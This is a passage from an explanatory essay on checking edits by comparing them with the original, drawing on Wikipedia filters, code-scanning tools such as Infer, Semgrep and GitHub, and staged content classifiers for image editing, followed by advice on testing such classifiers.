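A filter can also use the old page to judge how much a change matters, since deleting half the text may be routine in a rough draft but probably isn't in one of the encyclopedia's best articles. Filter 365, which *Edit Filters as part of Wikipedia's socio-technical infrastructure* reproduces, looks for unusual changes to "featured or good content" by users without confirmed accounts. It triggers when such a user turns a long article into a redirect or changes its size by more than 15,000 bytes, and it checks the old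 text for the article's featured or good status.

Wikipedia's link blacklist, a list of web addresses that editors may not add, originally checked links already on the page as well as new ones, so an editor correcting a date could be unable to save the page because of someone else's link. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Spam blacklist, if match, check previous version and accept if URL present*, a user asked for the blacklist to accept links from the previous version and predicted that this would end most complaints. Developers made the change, and the blacklist now checks only new external links, according to MediaWiki's documentation.

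According to its source code in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage*, the program removes the old links from the list of new ones and checks the rest. If it has no page to compare with, it treats every link as new, which is a sensible default for any before-and-after check. In a comment, a programmer warns that people can still add more copies of an existing link.

One commenter pointed out that even after the change, editors would be unable to undo some vandalism, because restoring a deleted link counts as adding it, like uncovering the painted nude. In *Blacklisted links should mean the page can't be saved*, a user called mike.lifeguard+bugs asked Wikimedia to reverse the change because blacklisted links could now stay on pages. That request is still open, at low priority. Leaving an old spam link in place for a while does limited harm, so Wikimedia's choice seems reasonable for links, but it would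 be a bad model for material that a service is never allowed to process.

### Facebook's switch from a nightly list to each change

People may also be more willing to act on a warning about a change they have just made. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways of using Infer, a program that looks for faults in code without running it. At first, Infer examined Facebook's whole Android codebase every night. The team assigned 20 to 30 faults to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them, and the developers fixed almost none.

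The team then ran Infer on each change when a programmer submitted it for review, and by default reported only the faults that the change introduced. Developers fixed more than 70% of them. The analysis and the share of reports that were wrong, which the team had put at under 20%, were unchanged, so the improvement came from when and to whom Infer reported faults. Developers said they found it hard to switch between tasks, and that a fault from the nightly list might have nothing to do with their own work.

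The gap is very large, although this wasn't a controlled experiment, since the timing, recipients and mix of old and new faults all changed together. An image service could apply the same lesson by telling a blocked user which part of the edit caused the problem, instead of giving a general warning about the picture.

Infer also has to match old faults that have moved. It compares the type of fault and the error message but ignores the line number, so inserting comments doesn't make every fault below them look new. A check that compares pictures needs a similar tolerance if the editor shifts everything by a few pixels.

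Infer reports only on the change, but it analyzes more than the changed lines. In a 2017 look at bug fixes, Distefano and colleagues found that for some kinds of fault, including security faults, more than half of the fixes were for faults involving several functions.

### What current scanners read and report

Scanners differ both in how much code they read and in which findings they show to the programmer.

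| Scanner | Code it reads for a proposed change | Findings it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Changed files | Those absent from the original |
| GitLab | Changed files and the files that import them | Those in the files it scanned |
| AWS Security Agent | The whole project | Those on changed lines |
| GitHub | The programmer's branch | Those on changed lines |

Semgrep scans the result first, then scans the original only where it found something. In one example from Semgrep's documentation, the scan of the result covers 52 files and produces 60 findings, and the scan of the original covers 4 files. Score subtraction allows the same saving. Since s(x) can't be below zero, d can't be larger than s(x′), so the service needs to score the original only when the result's score is above the threshold.

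But Semgrep's diff-aware scans don't follow data from one file to another. In the invoice website, they could miss the danger whenever `read_invoice` and its caller are in different files.

GitLab partly solves this by also scanning the files that import a changed file. If a programmer adds the lines that open an invoice, the scan includes the caller, where the check on the name should be. But if a programmer later deletes that check from the caller, the scan leaves out the file containing `read_invoice`. GitLab reasons that a change to one file doesn't usually affect the files it imports. This approach is good for finding the code that a change affects, but judging the changed file can also require the code it calls. In roughly half of the vulnerable functions that Risse and colleagues studied, the missing fact was in a function that the vulnerable one called.

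A scan that includes more of the surrounding files can still miss a flaw that extends beyond them. *SAST GitLab Advanced SAST Diff-based Scanning* (smtan, 2025), a design document, gives an example in which file A imports B, B imports C and C imports D. Untrusted data enters in C and reaches a dangerous operation in A. If a programmer changes D, a scan that includes two levels of importing files covers C and B but not A, so it misses the flaw. GitLab runs a full scan after the change is merged into the main branch, partly to find what the quicker scan missed.

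AWS's tool reads the most code. It uses the complete project as context, partly to find changes that expose an existing vulnerability, but limits its findings to the changed lines (AWS, *Run a differential code scan with S3*). GitHub used to show programmers every alert that was new on their branch, but switched to alerts on changed lines in 2023 to make them more relevant (GitHub, *Code scanning shows more accurate and relevant alerts on pull requests*, 2023).

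That limit can hide harm caused by a deletion. When the programmer deletes the invoice check, the scanner may place its alert on the unchanged line that opens the file. To see the alert, the programmer would then have to open the full list of alerts for the branch, which GitHub provides through a link (*Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests*). It would be safer to report any finding that the change causes, wherever the scanner places it.

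### Adding a second check

In staged checking, a service runs its most careful check only on what a first check flags. Claude Code's auto mode works this way.

In the invented example of 100,000 edits, 1,000 of them harmful, the full-result check flags 920 harmful edits and 2,376 harmless ones. Suppose the service adds a before-and-after check that keeps 95% of those harmful edits blocked and clears 80% of those harmless ones. These rates are also invented.

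| | Edit-only check | Full-result check | Full-result check, then comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful edits caught | 700 | 920 | 874 |
| Harmful edits missed | 300 | 80 | 126 |
| False alarms | 495 | 2,376 | 475 |
| Precision | 59% | 28% | 65% |
| Total cost if a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm | 1,995 | 2,776 | 1,105 |
| Total cost if a miss is 100 times as bad | 30,495 | 10,376 | 13,075 |

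The two checks together catch 174 more harmful edits than the edit-only check and raise 20 fewer false alarms. An 80% clearance rate is plausible here because 1,980 of the 2,376 false alarms were on pictures whose unchanged part looked sensitive, and comparing the result with the original shows that this part was already there.

Adding the comparison avoids 1,901 false alarms but misses 46 more harmful edits, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 41 times as bad as a false alarm. The service could use it for swimwear and leave it out for the most serious categories. The result also depends heavily on the share of harmful edits that the comparison keeps blocked. If that share were 75% instead of 95%, the total caught would fall to 690, fewer than the edit-only check catches by itself.

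The comparison never receives the harmful edits that the first check misses, so even a perfect comparison would not catch those 80. The first check therefore needs a low threshold and input that includes the facts that determine whether an edit is harmful. If the service put the edit-only check first to save money, that check would let 300 harmful edits through.

Staging saves a lot of computation because only 3,296 of the 100,000 edits reach the comparison. If the comparison uses 20 times as much computation as the full-result check, the two stages together use about 8% of the computation needed to run the comparison on every edit. The remaining drawback is a delay for people whose edits are flagged, and 72% of those edits are harmless.

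Wikipedia's filters save time in a similar way within a single rule. MediaWiki stops testing a rule as soon as one condition fails, so the documented advice to volunteers is to put slow conditions last. On the Italian Wikipedia, 135 active filters took about half a second per edit, with peaks of 15 seconds. Volunteers removed a slow variable from one filter and halved the use of another slow variable in a different filter, and the average time per edit fell to 50 milliseconds.

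Facebook's security scanner, Zoncolan, decides in stages who receives a warning. It comments directly on a change for very reliable types of alarm, and sends less certain alarms to a security engineer on duty. Other alarms are listed in the results of a regular scan of the whole codebase. According to Distefano and colleagues, only about a third of its categories were active for individual changes, yet in six months it stopped 211 severe faults in those changes and found 122 through the full scan.

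The full scan gives Facebook another chance to find a fault, though possibly after the faulty code has gone live. An image service has no such chance once a user has downloaded the picture, although a social network that hosts it can still find it later and take it down.

### A test that separates the effects

To find out which view works best, a developer needs edits that differ in one respect at a time. The councillor example gives a small version:

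| Edit | Councillor at a school fair | Actor in a drinks advert | Paid model in swimwear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup becomes a vodka bottle | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Cup becomes a water bottle | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The top row shows the same edit in three different surroundings. A good classifier should react to the councillor but not to the swimwear. A check that sees only the edit receives almost the same patch each time, so it will either miss the harmful edit or block the two harmless ones. The councillor column shows two different edits in the same surroundings, and a classifier that blocks both is reacting to the councillor rather than the bottle.

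The developer should run each case through every view with the same underlying classifier, and set the thresholds so that every view blocks the same share of ordinary harmless edits. Otherwise, a view could appear to catch more harm only because it blocks more of everything. Adding a view that outlines the changed region would show whether the classifier lacks information or just has trouble finding the edit. The test also needs harmless edits to forbidden pictures and changes made in small steps, since comparing the result with the original can fail on both.

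Because the classifier judges the same edits under every view, the developer can compare two views with McNemar's test. Suppose the classifier's verdicts differ between two views on 60 of 1,000 edits, and the verdict is right with the wider view on 40 of them and with the narrower view on 20. The test statistic is (40 − 20)² / 60, or about 6.7, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

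Yang and colleagues' test of image editors already pairs the same instructions with different pictures, but it tests complete services, so it can't be used to compare how much context a classifier should see.

The test pictures can be hard to make. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) planned to build its test set, SafeEditBench, by turning safe pictures into harmful ones and harmful pictures into safe ones. But the editing tool, Google's Nano Banana, refused to generate explicitly harmful content, so the edits could go only from harmful to safe. If all the safe pictures in a test are edited and all the harmful ones are untouched photographs, a classifier could score well by detecting signs of editing. Making a trivial edit to the harmful pictures with the same tool would reduce this problem, if the tool accepts them. An editing model running on the developer's own computers may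 refuse less, but some material is illegal to make or keep, even for a test.

The developer should report missed harm and false alarms separately for different sizes of changed region, such as under 1% of the picture, 1% to 10%, and more than 10%. An average could hide a complete failure on small edits, which may almost disappear when a classifier shrinks the picture. For code, the developer should group results by the number of changed lines and by their distance from the code that determines whether the change is safe.

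The developer should report delay and computing time in the same table as the errors, because a more accurate verdict is no use if it comes too late. Facebook wanted Infer to finish in 15 to 20 minutes on average, because scanning a whole program could take more than an hour, and by then the reviewers might have moved on. Someone editing a photograph will probably wait only a few seconds. The developer should also report the time taken by the slowest 5% of checks as well as the average, because in a staged system most checks finish quickly and the flagged edits account for most of the waiting.
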